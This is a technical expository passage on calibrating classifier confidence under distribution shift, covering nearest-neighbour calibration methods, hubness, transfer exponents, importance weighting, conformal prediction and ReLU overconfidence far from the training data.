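Another approach keeps the network's own answer and uses distance to correct its confidence. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replace the single fitted number of temperature scaling with a number S that depends on the input. Their method, density-aware calibration, works as follows:

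1. It takes the input's feature vectors from several layers of the network and scales each to length 1.
2. In each layer l, it measures the distance s_l to the k-th nearest training example.
3. It computes S = w_0 + Σ_l w_l s_l.
4. It divides the final scores by S and applies the softmax.

Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on labelled validation images from the training distribution. They don't allow negative weights on distances, so a larger distance can only lower the confidence. The predicted class stays the same.

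For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 4 and a single layer has w_0 = 1 and w_1 = 2, a distance of 0.1 gives S = 1.2 and a confidence of 97%, and a distance of 0.5 gives a confidence of 88%. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the confidence can't fall below 69%, or below 88% if the scores differ by 10. The correction is therefore limited, while the scores of a ReLU network can keep growing as an input moves away from the data.

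Their main tests simulated distribution shift with 18 types of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The table shows the ECE averaged over clean and corrupted images.

| Network | Temperature scaling | With distances added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.042 | 0.038 |

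The gains were largest under heavy corruption. For BiT-M, a network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, adding distances lowered the ECE by 0.064 at the greatest strength but raised it by 0.005 on clean images. The vision transformer already had an ECE of 0.038 before any recalibration, so adding distances only undid the harm from temperature scaling. Distances made one combination clearly worse: the ECE of a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, recalibrated with a small neural network, rose from 0.110 to 0.150. Tomani and colleagues also tested images of objects from classes outside ImageNet, where the AUROC with temperature scaling rose only from 0.849 to 0.855.

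Density-aware calibration doesn't consider whether the neighbours' labels match the network's answer. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, add this information. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies the final scores by

W = α × average of exp(−d / τ) + λ × (share of neighbours with the predicted label + b)

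Here d is the distance to each neighbour. The first term falls with distance and the second rises with agreement. Hashimoto and colleagues fit α, τ, λ and b on validation examples. The next table uses the values from their illustration (α = λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and b = 0.1) for two classes whose scores differ by 4.

| Neighbours with the predicted label | All at distance 0 | All at distance 2 | Extremely far away |
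|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| 5 of 10 | 96% | 81% | 77% |
| 0 of 10 | 90% | 62% | 55% |

Disagreement lowers the confidence sharply, but the confidence is still 90% when ten distant neighbours agree. The formula adds the two terms, so agreement can offset distance. If it multiplied them, the confidence in this example would fall to 50% far from the data.

The label term helped when a model trained on film reviews was tested on restaurant reviews. It lowered the average confidence of wrong answers from 82% to 72%, but that of right answers only from 95% to 93%.

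### Smoothing predictions during training

NeSCal, the method in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026), uses neighbours only during training. It first trains a network normally, then links each training example to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space. For the rest of training, it penalises differences between the class probabilities of linked examples, gradually reducing the weight of that penalty. The finished network does not search for neighbours, so its confidence includes no direct measure of distance from the training data.

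Horowitz and Gal also work out when such smoothing can help. Suppose two neighbours have the same predicted class. Their true probabilities of being right are a₁ and a₂, and the errors in their stated confidences are e₁ and e₂. Giving both the average of their two confidences lowers the total expected squared error exactly when

(a₁ − a₂)² < expected value of (e₁ − e₂)²

If two neighbours' answers are each right with probability 80% and their confidences are 95% and 75%, averaging the confidences gives 85% for both and lowers the total squared error from 0.025 to 0.005. If both confidences are 95% instead, averaging changes nothing, so it can't remove overconfidence that neighbours share. If the true probabilities are 90% and 50% and both confidences are correct, averaging moves both to 70%, which makes each wrong by 20 points.

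The choice of neighbours matters. On CIFAR-100, Horowitz and Gal measured the average negative log probability given to the correct class, where lower is better. It was 0.88 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.80 with a penalty on links between neighbours, and 1.04 with the same penalty on random links.

They also tested the networks on corrupted images. Focal loss, in the last column, is a training method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

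| Training images | ECE, clean, NeSCal | ECE, corrupted, ordinary network | ECE, corrupted, NeSCal | ECE, corrupted, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.089 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.040 | 0.214 | 0.186 | 0.128 |

Most of the miscalibration under corruption remained after neighbourhood smoothing, and focal loss, which uses no neighbours, had a much lower ECE. However, NeSCal raised accuracy on corrupted images in all five image settings, for example from 47.6% to 49.3% with the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

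### Does the mapping from distance to probability survive shift?

Developers convert a distance into a probability by fitting a mapping, such as the weights of density-aware calibration, to held-out examples with known answers. The mapping can be accurate for the distribution of those examples and wrong for another, even if the relation between input and label is the same for both.

One reason the mapping from distance to confidence can lose calibration is that it averages over different kinds of input at the same distance, such as blurred and dark images. If a new camera produces more of the kind that the network often gets wrong, accuracy at that distance falls but the mapping gives the same confidence. The mapping stays calibrated if the network is equally likely to be right on all inputs with the same distance and softmax scores, or if the mix of inputs doesn't change.

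The other reason is that held-out data contain few large distances. If 99% of 10,000 held-out images have distances below 0.6, only 100 images determine the mapping beyond that point. At still larger distances, confidence depends on the form of the equation. Density-aware calibration and kNN-UE could fit the same held-out data about equally well but assign different confidence to a very distant input.

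Hashimoto and colleagues found both success and failure. They fitted each mapping on one kind of text and tested it on others. In the table, the first row for each task is for the kind of text used for fitting.

| Task | Test text | ECE, softmax | ECE, kNN-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | Film reviews | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| | Restaurant reviews | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI, several genres | 0.084 | 0.014 |
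| | SNLI, another dataset | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| Finding names in text | Broadcast news | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| | Newswire | 0.171 | 0.075 |
| | Telephone conversations | 0.212 | 0.142 |

The mapping worked almost as well on the first two tasks, but these were mild tests, because the shift hardly affected the calibration of the plain softmax either. When the network had to find names in telephone conversations, the ECE of kNN-UE was eight times as high as on broadcast news. kNN-UE was still better calibrated than the softmax, but it was no longer well calibrated.

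Density-aware calibration had almost the same results on names, with an ECE of 0.016 on broadcast news and 0.144 on telephone conversations. It did slightly worse than kNN-UE on the other two tasks under shift. The comparison may be unfair to density-aware calibration, because Hashimoto and colleagues used the distances from every layer, while Tomani and colleagues selected a few layers and found that using all of them didn't necessarily help.

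### Neighbours in many dimensions

All of these methods assume that the nearest examples are close enough to be relevant. When each input has many measurements, this assumption can fail even for familiar inputs. Suppose the training data fill a cube evenly. In d dimensions, a smaller cube that contains 1% of the data must have sides 0.01^(1/d) times as long. In ten dimensions that is 0.63, so the neighbourhood covers 63% of the range of every measurement.

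Distances also become more alike relative to their average as the number of measurements, d, grows. If each measurement is an independent standard Gaussian, the distance between two random points averages roughly √(2d), while its standard deviation stays close to 1.

| Dimensions | Side of a cube with 1% of uniform data | Average distance between two Gaussian points | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
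|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 4.4 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 14.1 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 44.7 | 2% |

In 1,000 dimensions, almost all examples are about equally far from a given input, so being among the nearest ten means little. The density estimate k/(nV) also becomes extremely sensitive to distance, because V grows as the d-th power of the distance. A 10% larger distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of 2.6 in ten dimensions and about 10^85 in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. This is a good reason to use the distance itself, as density-aware calibration and kNN-UE do.

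However, confidence may not depend much on finding the exact neighbours. Hashimoto and colleagues sped up kNN-UE by combining three search shortcuts. On broadcast news, the faster search returned just 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours, but the ECE rose only from 0.018 to 0.021.

### Hubs

In high dimensions, some training examples become neighbours of very many others, and many become neighbours of none. Researchers call this hubness, and the two kinds of example hubs and antihubs. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain how it arises in Gaussian data. Two random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

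squared distance between x and y ≈ (squared length of x) + (squared length of y)

A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore also closer to almost every other point. If we remove it, the next most central points become the hubs.

Hubs can distort a vote. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of every training example, an example appears on ten lists on average. A hub that appears on 500 lists has 50 times the average influence, and if its label is wrong, the error affects all 500 votes. An antihub, which appears on no lists, counts towards the size of the training set but contributes to no vote.

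The distance score has a related weakness. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, training points are typically about 44.7 apart, while the exact centre is only about 31.6 from each of them. A score based on neighbour distance would rate the centre as more familiar than the training examples, although practically none of them lie near it. Salvy and colleagues show a similar effect by placing real and computer-generated points on spheres of different sizes, so that the two sets never overlap. In high dimensions, the generated points still appeared closer to real points than real points were to each other, and all the standard distance-based measures of overlap wrongly gave scores above zero.

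According to work that Salvy and colleagues cite, hubness comes from differences in density, because a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser. More data from the same distribution doesn't remove these differences. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, even in high dimensions. But scaling real feature vectors to length 1 doesn't eliminate hubness, because the vectors are still denser in some directions than in others.

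One correction for hubness divides the distance between two examples by the square root of the product of their average neighbour distances. This makes examples in dense regions less likely to become hubs. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating the correction several times reduced hubness the most on all 17 combinations of data and features. For a new input, the repeated correction ranks the neighbours, which is enough for a vote, but it doesn't supply the corrected distance that a novelty score needs. Salvy and colleagues therefore extended the method to compute one. Their tests concern the quality of generated data, not the calibration of a classifier.

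### The scale of the features

Which examples are nearest depends on the units. Suppose a new patient is 30 years old and has a temperature of 40 °C. One training patient is 35 with the same temperature, and another is 30 with a temperature of 37 °C. If we measure age in years, the first is 5 units away and the second is 3 units away, so the second is nearer, despite having no fever. If we measure age in decades, the first is 0.5 units away and becomes the nearer one.

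A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its standard deviation. The units then no longer matter, but an irrelevant measurement gets as much influence as a relevant one. In a network's feature space, training usually enlarges the differences that separate the training classes and can shrink others, including those that distinguish a novel input. The novel input's features may then be close to those of training examples. Kotelevskii and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a constraint that limits how much distances can shrink or stretch, although NUQ also worked reasonably well without it.

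Density-aware calibration scales every feature vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction. An input can then be at distance zero from a training example even if its features are ten times as large as any in the training set. This scaling improved OOD detection for Sun and colleagues, according to Roschewitz and Glocker, who didn't need it for their own accuracy estimates. Whether scaling helps seems to depend on the network and the task.

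### Intrinsic dimension

The examples with cubes and Gaussians assume that data spread out in every direction, which real data rarely do. Suppose each input has 2,048 features, but all the inputs lie along one smooth curve. A single number then determines an input's position, and the ten nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced examples cover only about 1% of the curve. The intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data really vary, is one in this case, and it affects neighbour methods more than the number of features does.

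Horowitz and Gal's experiments offer some support. They compressed the features of their ResNet-50 networks to 50 dimensions before searching for neighbours. On CIFAR-10 this did no harm. The error measure based on the negative logarithm went from 0.184 to 0.178, a change about as large as the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.803 to 0.836, so 50 dimensions were apparently too few to represent the neighbourhoods of 100 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, images linked as neighbours in the full feature space had the same predicted class 54% of the time, while random pairs would agree about 0.5% of the time if the predictions were spread evenly.

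Even when the intrinsic dimension of real data is far below the nominal one, it can be high enough to distort which examples count as neighbours. Salvy and colleagues cite earlier findings that hubness depends on intrinsic dimension, so compressing the features doesn't reduce it unless information is lost. They still found hubness in modern feature spaces, which typically have thousands of dimensions.

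## How covariate shift changes the error behind a count

The error formula for a fixed cell assumes that new inputs follow the training distribution. Under covariate shift, test inputs can fall mostly in cells with few training examples, which the counts reveal. Test inputs can also occupy a different part of a cell from the training examples in it, and the cell's count does not reveal this.

### Thinning

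Suppose 1,000 training inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 3x², so they are denser towards 1, while test inputs are uniform over the same range. We divide the range into ten equal cells. A cell from a to b contains a share b³ − a³ of the training distribution and a tenth of the test distribution. The table shows four of the cells. We calculate the standard error for a true rate of 50%, and the last column is Hoeffding's margin with δ = 0.05.

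| Cell | Expected training examples | Standard error | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 61 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 271 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The squared sampling error in a cell is p(1 − p)/n. If p is similar in all cells, the average over test inputs depends on the average of 1/n:

(1/10) × (1/1 + 1/7 + 1/19 + … + 1/271) = 0.127

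With uniform training inputs, the expected count in each cell would be 100 and the average would be 0.01. The shift therefore makes the average squared sampling error about 13 times as large. The first cell accounts for 79% of this error, although it receives only a tenth of the test inputs. The calculation uses expected counts, but in 37% of training sets the first cell is empty and its confidence comes from the prior alone.

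Developers can see this problem in the counts and margins without knowing anything about the test distribution. An accuracy test on held-out training data would not reveal it, because only one held-out example in a thousand falls in that cell.

### Movement inside a cell

Suppose a cell has 900 training examples in its left half, all positive, and 100 in its right half, all negative. The frequency of positives is 90%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If all test inputs in this cell come from the right half, the model answers "positive" with 90% confidence and is wrong every time. With ten million training examples in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.01 points, but every answer would still be wrong.

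The earlier formula split the squared error into sampling error and variation within the cell. Shift adds a third term:

mean squared error on test inputs = p(1 − p)/n + variance of the true rate among test inputs + (p − p_test)²

Here p and p_test are the cell's average rates for training and test inputs, respectively. In the example, the variance is zero because all test inputs are negative, but the last term, which doesn't depend on n, is 0.9², or 0.81.

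When covariate shift leaves a cell with few training inputs, those inputs are usually also distributed differently within the cell from the test inputs. In the ten-cell example, training inputs in the first cell are concentrated towards its upper end, with a mean of 0.075, while test inputs have a mean of 0.05. If the true rate at x equals x, the training frequency in that cell is too high by 2.5 percentage points on average. In the last cell, where the training density is nearly constant, the difference is only 0.2 points.

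Developers can detect movement between the two halves from unlabelled test inputs, by comparing how training and test inputs divide between them. Whether the movement matters depends on the labels, because it would do no harm if both halves had the same rate.

### Smooth labels and shared support

Theories of covariate shift limit the effect of movement by assuming that the true rate changes gradually. The usual condition, named after Otto Hölder, is

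|rate at x − rate at x′| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)^β

with β between 0 and 1. For β = 1 and L = 1, the rates at two inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1, so movement inside a cell of width 0.1 can't shift its average rate by more than that. The cell with a jump from all positive to all negative violates the condition. Data can contradict a proposed L where there are plenty of examples, but not in the sparse regions where the assumption matters most.

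The theories also assume that the test support lies inside the training support, because otherwise some test inputs would fall where training data never appears, however much is collected. Under both assumptions, smaller cells reduce the harm from movement but make thinning worse.

### Transfer exponents

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how fast training data thin out relative to test data. With distances scaled so that the largest is 1, the transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

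training mass within r of x ≥ C × r^γ × test mass within r of x

for every x in the test support and every r up to 1. "Mass" means the probability that an input falls there. In the example with density 3x², the training mass within r of zero is r³ and the test mass is r, so γ is 2. At r = 0.1, the region has a hundredth as much training mass as test mass. At r = 0.01, it has a ten-thousandth.

γ is 0 if the test density is never more than a fixed multiple of the training density. It is infinite if part of the test support lies outside the training support, or if the training density falls to zero faster than any power of the distance. γ also depends on the direction of the shift. If training inputs fill a cube and test inputs lie on a plane through it, γ is 1 because the plane has one fewer dimension, but swapping the two distributions makes γ infinite.

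The transfer exponent depends on the worst test input, even if few inputs are like it. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over test inputs instead. The integrated transfer exponent is the smallest a for which

average over test inputs x of 1 / (training mass within r of x) ≤ C × r^(−a)

Multiplying the training mass by n gives the expected count of training points within r of x. Dividing the whole average by n therefore gives roughly the average of 1/count, as in the thinning example, except that each cell is now centred on a test input.

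For fixed cells, *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (Galbraith and Kpotufe, 2023) divides each cell's test mass by its training mass and sums the ratios. Without shift, each ratio is 1, so the sum is the number of cells.

| Cells | Sum without shift | Sum with training density 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 127 |
| 20 | 20 | 515 |
| 100 | 100 | 13,000 |

Doubling the number of cells doubles the sum without shift but roughly quadruples it with shift, so the exponent rises from 1 to 2.

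### How the exponent replaces the dimension

Pathak and colleagues analyse a method that averages the labels of all training examples within r of the test input and returns zero if there are none. With labels of 0 and 1, this average is an estimate of the true rate. Every label comes from within r, so the smoothness condition limits the squared error from movement and variation to L² r^(2β). The sampling error is proportional to 1/count. The chance of finding no example is at most 1/(n × training mass), so it adds a term of the same form. Together:

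mean squared error ≤ constant × ( r^(2β) + r^(−a) / n )

The two terms balance when r is proportional to n^(−1/(2β + a)), and the error then falls as n^(−2β/(2β + a)). Without shift, a equals d for inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. A shift with a = 2 therefore makes the error in a one-dimensional problem fall as slowly as it would in a two-dimensional problem without shift.

We could also derive a rate from the transfer exponent by replacing a with γ + d. That guarantee is valid but weaker, because it applies the sparsest region's bound to every test input. For the density 3x², γ + d is 3, while a is 2.

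A bounded density ratio is much less harmful. If the test density is at most b times the training density everywhere, Pathak and colleagues show that n training examples are about as useful as n/b examples from the test distribution. If b = 5, then 1,000 training examples are about as useful as 200 test examples, and the exponent of n in the error stays the same. In the example with density 3x², the ratio is 1/(3x²), which grows without limit near zero.

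### What "optimal" means for these rates

Pathak and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rate for every pair of distributions with the same exponent. Their proof constructs pairs in which test inputs fall in many small gaps in the training data. When the shift is smoother, a method can do better by using wide neighbourhoods where data are sparse and narrow ones where they are dense.

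*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) reports faster rates of this kind when the training density follows a power of x and the test inputs are uniform. The table applies these results to the training density 3x² with β = 1 and omits logarithmic factors.

| Situation | Squared error falls as | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
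| No shift | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as much |
| Shift, width adapted to the local density | n^(−3/5) | 46 times |
| Shift, one width everywhere | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Guarantee from the transfer exponent alone | n^(−2/5) | 316 times |

Both kinds of exponent become infinite when inputs can take arbitrarily large values, because some test inputs lie where the training mass is practically zero. Zamolodtchikov instead averages (1/training density)^s over test inputs and finds how large s can get before the average becomes infinite. If both densities fall exponentially and the training density falls twice as fast, that limit is 1/2. With one measurement and β = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3). The theory doesn't cover Gaussian inputs, but *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) does, with conditions on averages of the density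 ratio.

### Choosing a cell without knowing the shift

The best width depends on the shift, which developers rarely know. Galbraith and Kpotufe choose a cell for each test input from nested cells, using only counts and frequencies. Their program starts with the smallest cell and computes the interval

frequency ± 2c / √count

If the interval contains 50%, the program moves to the next larger cell and keeps only the overlap between the two intervals. It stops when the overlap lies entirely on one side of 50%, or when there is no overlap, which suggests that the larger cell mixes different rates.

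Galbraith and Kpotufe set c to 1/4 in their experiments because the value from the proof was much too cautious. If the smallest cell contains 3 positives out of 4, the interval runs from 50% to 100%. It includes 50%, so the program continues to the next cell. If that cell contains 13 positives out of 16, its interval runs from 69% to 94%, which is entirely above 50%, and the program answers "positive". Galbraith and Kpotufe prove that this procedure matches the rate of the best single cell size for the shift, up to a logarithmic factor.

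Galbraith and Kpotufe's guarantee concerns the choice of class, which can be much easier than estimating the rate of positives. Suppose that rate equals x at each point x, so the correct class changes at 0.5, and the training data thin out near zero. Even a poor estimate near zero will usually fall below 50% and so give the correct class. They show that once the training set is large enough, the classification error depends on thinning near 0.5 and no longer on thinning near zero. The error in the stated confidence doesn't improve in this way, because 70% confidence in "negative" is still miscalibrated where 99% of cases are negative.

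### How many Mondrian trees a shift requires

Random cells add another difficulty because some are very small. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) studies this for Mondrian trees. Unlike the trees of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, these have boundaries that don't depend on the training data. The time limit, λ, sets the cell size. With one measurement, boundaries are 1/λ apart on average.

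For each test input, the method takes its cell in each of M trees and pools all the training labels in those cells. An example that falls in several of the cells counts several times. An ordinary forest would instead average the trees' separate frequencies. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure the shift by

average over test inputs and random trees of 1 / (training mass in the M cells combined)

They take uniform test inputs and training inputs with density (α + 1)x^α, where α is a whole number above 1. The running example has α = 2. They prove that this measure is infinite for up to α trees, while α + 2 or more trees achieve the rate n^(−2β/(2β + α)). Neither result covers α + 1 trees. The integrated transfer exponent for this shift is α, so the rate matches that of Pathak and colleagues. (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly list the ordinary transfer exponent as α + 1, but the definition gives α.)

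The infinite value comes from tiny cells near zero. A cell extends a random distance to the right of the test input. With λ = 10, this distance averages 0.1 but is below 0.01 for 9.5% of cells. If the test input is also within 0.01 of zero, the whole cell lies below 0.02. For α = 2, its training mass is then at most 0.02³, or one example in 125,000.

With several trees, all M cells have to be this short. Let t be the farthest distance that any of them extends to the right:

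1. For small t, the probability density of this farthest distance is proportional to t^(M − 1).
2. A test input lies within t of zero with probability t.
3. The combined cells of such an input have a training mass of at most (2t)^(α + 1), so 1/mass is at least proportional to t^(−α − 1).

Multiplying these factors gives t^(M − 1 − α), whose integral down to t = 0 is infinite if M is at most α. More trees make it less likely that every cell is tiny. With λ = 10, the chance that no cell extends more than 0.01 to the right is 9.5% for one tree, 0.9% for two and 0.008% for four. Fixed cells avoid this problem because they have a minimum width.

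A few trees can still work when the measure is infinite. If the combined cells contain no training examples, the method returns zero, and the resulting error is bounded. The error bound therefore caps 1/mass at n. For α = 2 and β = 1, the tiny cells of a single tree then contribute a term of about λ n^(1/3) instead of infinity. Dividing this term by n and balancing it against the smoothness term λ^(−2) gives a rate of n^(−4/9), only slightly slower than the n^(−1/2) that four trees achieve.

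The optimal rate requires finer cells as data accumulate, with λ growing as n^(1/(2β + α)). Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly give the correct exponent in their general result, but a later line reverses its sign, which would make the cells coarser as n grows.

The number of trees required is small compared with the 50 or 100 in the forests of earlier sections. For α = 2, the bound's constant falls from about 1,040 with four trees to about 276 with seven or eight, then rises again. The rise occurs because the proof becomes loose for large ensembles, so the bound doesn't show how many trees are best. The result also covers only one measurement and boundaries set independently of the data, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary random forests.

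### Importance weighting

If developers know how the input distribution has changed, they can correct for movement inside a cell. Importance weighting gives each training example the weight

w(x) = test density at x / training density at x

The weighted frequency is the total weight of the positive examples in the cell divided by the total weight of all its examples. The table shows the result for different test distributions, using the cell with 900 positives on the left and 100 negatives on the right. The effective number of examples is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted ones.

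| Test inputs from the right half | True rate | Plain frequency | Weighted frequency | Effective examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 360 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 123 |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 100 |

Weighting removes the bias here but reduces the effective number of examples, so error margins should be computed from that number instead of the raw count. If the right half had no training examples, no weights could recover its rate. The method therefore requires overlap: the training density must be positive wherever the test density is.

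Weighting can't make up for having too few training examples in a cell. If a cell contains one example, its weight cancels and the frequency remains 0% or 100%. Kpotufe and Martinet prove a more general limit for classification, a lower bound on the error that holds even for a method that knows both input distributions exactly, so knowing the density ratio doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

Overlap can also be too weak to be useful. With training density 3x², an example at x = 1 has weight 0.33, one at 0.1 has weight 33, and one at 0.01 has weight 3,333. The average squared weight is infinite. If developers used these weights to estimate the model's accuracy on the test distribution, a few examples near zero would dominate the result.

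In practice, developers usually have to estimate the ratio. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell unlabelled test inputs from training inputs. If it gives an input probability c of being a test input, the estimated weight is

c / (1 − c) × (number of training inputs / number of test inputs)

With equal numbers of training and test inputs, c = 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and c = 0.9 gives 9, so a modest error in c can more than double the weight. The second classifier's own probabilities must therefore be calibrated, including where it has few training inputs to learn from. Galbraith and Kpotufe add that the density ratio may not exist, for example when training inputs fill a cube and test inputs lie on a plane through it. Even then, cell frequencies can converge to the right rates.

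### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single confidence, and aims for the set to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version, which uses n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training:

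1. For each calibration example, the program computes a score that is high when the true label looks unusual to the model.
2. It takes the score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, it includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though the prediction sets then tend to be large.

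Under covariate shift, the calibration examples and new examples are no longer exchangeable. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, 90 easy ones with low scores and 9 hard ones with high scores. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which belongs to an easy example. If all new inputs are hard, almost none of their prediction sets will contain the true label.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration score a share in proportion to w(x). The new input also gets a share, and the program treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 90%. In the example, the easy inputs have zero weight, and the nine hard ones and the new input have 10% each. The threshold becomes the highest of the nine hard scores, which restores 90% coverage.

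With only eight hard examples, their shares would add up to 89%, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every label. Having too few hard examples therefore produces uninformative sets rather than false certainty, as long as the weights are right. The exact guarantee needs overlap and the true density ratio. With estimated weights, coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on the error in those weights.

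Even exact coverage is an average over test inputs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a population in which the model memorised 90% of the cases during training and fails on the rest. Sets that cover all the memorised cases reach 90% coverage even if they are wrong for every unfamiliar input.

Their own method needs a small labelled sample from the test population instead of a density ratio. They use part of the sample to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the original model's answer is right. The audit model's inputs can include softmax scores and the distance to the training data. They use the rest to set the conformal threshold. Since those examples come from the same distribution as the new inputs, the average guarantee holds whatever the shift.

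A labelled test example can also be much more useful than a training example for estimating the rates themselves. The results of Pathak and colleagues imply that for density 3x², uniform test inputs and β = 1, N training examples are about as useful as N^(3/4) labelled test examples in the worst case for that exponent, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 1,000 labelled test examples.

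## Uncertainty from learned parameters, compared with counts and distances

A method that computes uncertainty from a network's fitted weights has no direct record of how many training examples were near a given input. Its estimates far from the training data depend on how its formula happens to extrapolate.

### Why softmax confidence rises far from the data

A ReLU network has finitely many activation regions and computes one linear function in each. Suppose an input moves outwards along a ray, with its position given by t times a fixed vector. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray can't return to a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. There, every class score is linear in t, and the gap between the highest score and the next grows in proportion to t.

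Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that softmax confidence tends to 100% along almost every ray. The proof requires that no two class scores have identical slopes within a region, which is almost always true after ordinary training. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.3t, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3t)), which is 57% at t = 1, 95% at t = 10 and almost 100% at t = 100. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. If we divide the scores by 10, the confidence reaches 95% at t = 100.

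Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST. When they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. They had scaled the images specifically to reach high confidence, but the CIFAR-10 network also gave unscaled noise a mean confidence of 82.5%.

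They then added noise images to the training data, altered each one to raise the network's confidence as far as possible within a limit, and penalised the resulting confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images, it stayed at 76%. Scaling the noise images could still push confidence to 99.9%, though the median factor needed rose to 45.3.

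A different architecture avoids the problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each class score is a weighted sum of exp(−γ × distance²) over the training examples. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of K classes about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove how far is far enough. The confidence is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

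r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, r has to be at least 2.5. The RBF network achieves this by using distances to stored examples, much as a neighbour method does.

### Ensembles settle at a fixed level

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its confidence is the average of the members' softmax probabilities, and disagreement between members serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar set of predictions from one network by switching off random units on each pass.

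Far from the data, each member's probability for a class approaches 0% or 100%, so the average approaches the share of members that favour that class. If three of five members reach 100% "positive" and two reach 0%, the ensemble's confidence is 60%. The entropy measure for forests would give 0.97 bits of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. If all five members favour the same class, the confidence is 100% and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Moving the input further from the data changes neither result.

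Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), prove a general version of this for inputs in which one measurement grows without limit. Their theorem covers four common uncertainty measures: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across members, the entropy of the average prediction, and the epistemic part of that entropy. All four converge to fixed values if, in each member's final region, every class score has a nonzero slope along every measurement. The condition fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis. It failed at about 6% of the plotted points in one of their simulated examples.

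Uncertainty that levels off far from the training data can still be high. An ensemble whose confidence settles at 60% on distant inputs would flag them if its confidence on familiar inputs is usually 95%. The theorem therefore rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but an ensemble can still detect distant inputs if its members disagree enough. In the simulations, ordinary ensembles and dropout had large open areas of constant certainty, while an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ had fewer. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level of uncertainty depends on how much the members differ.

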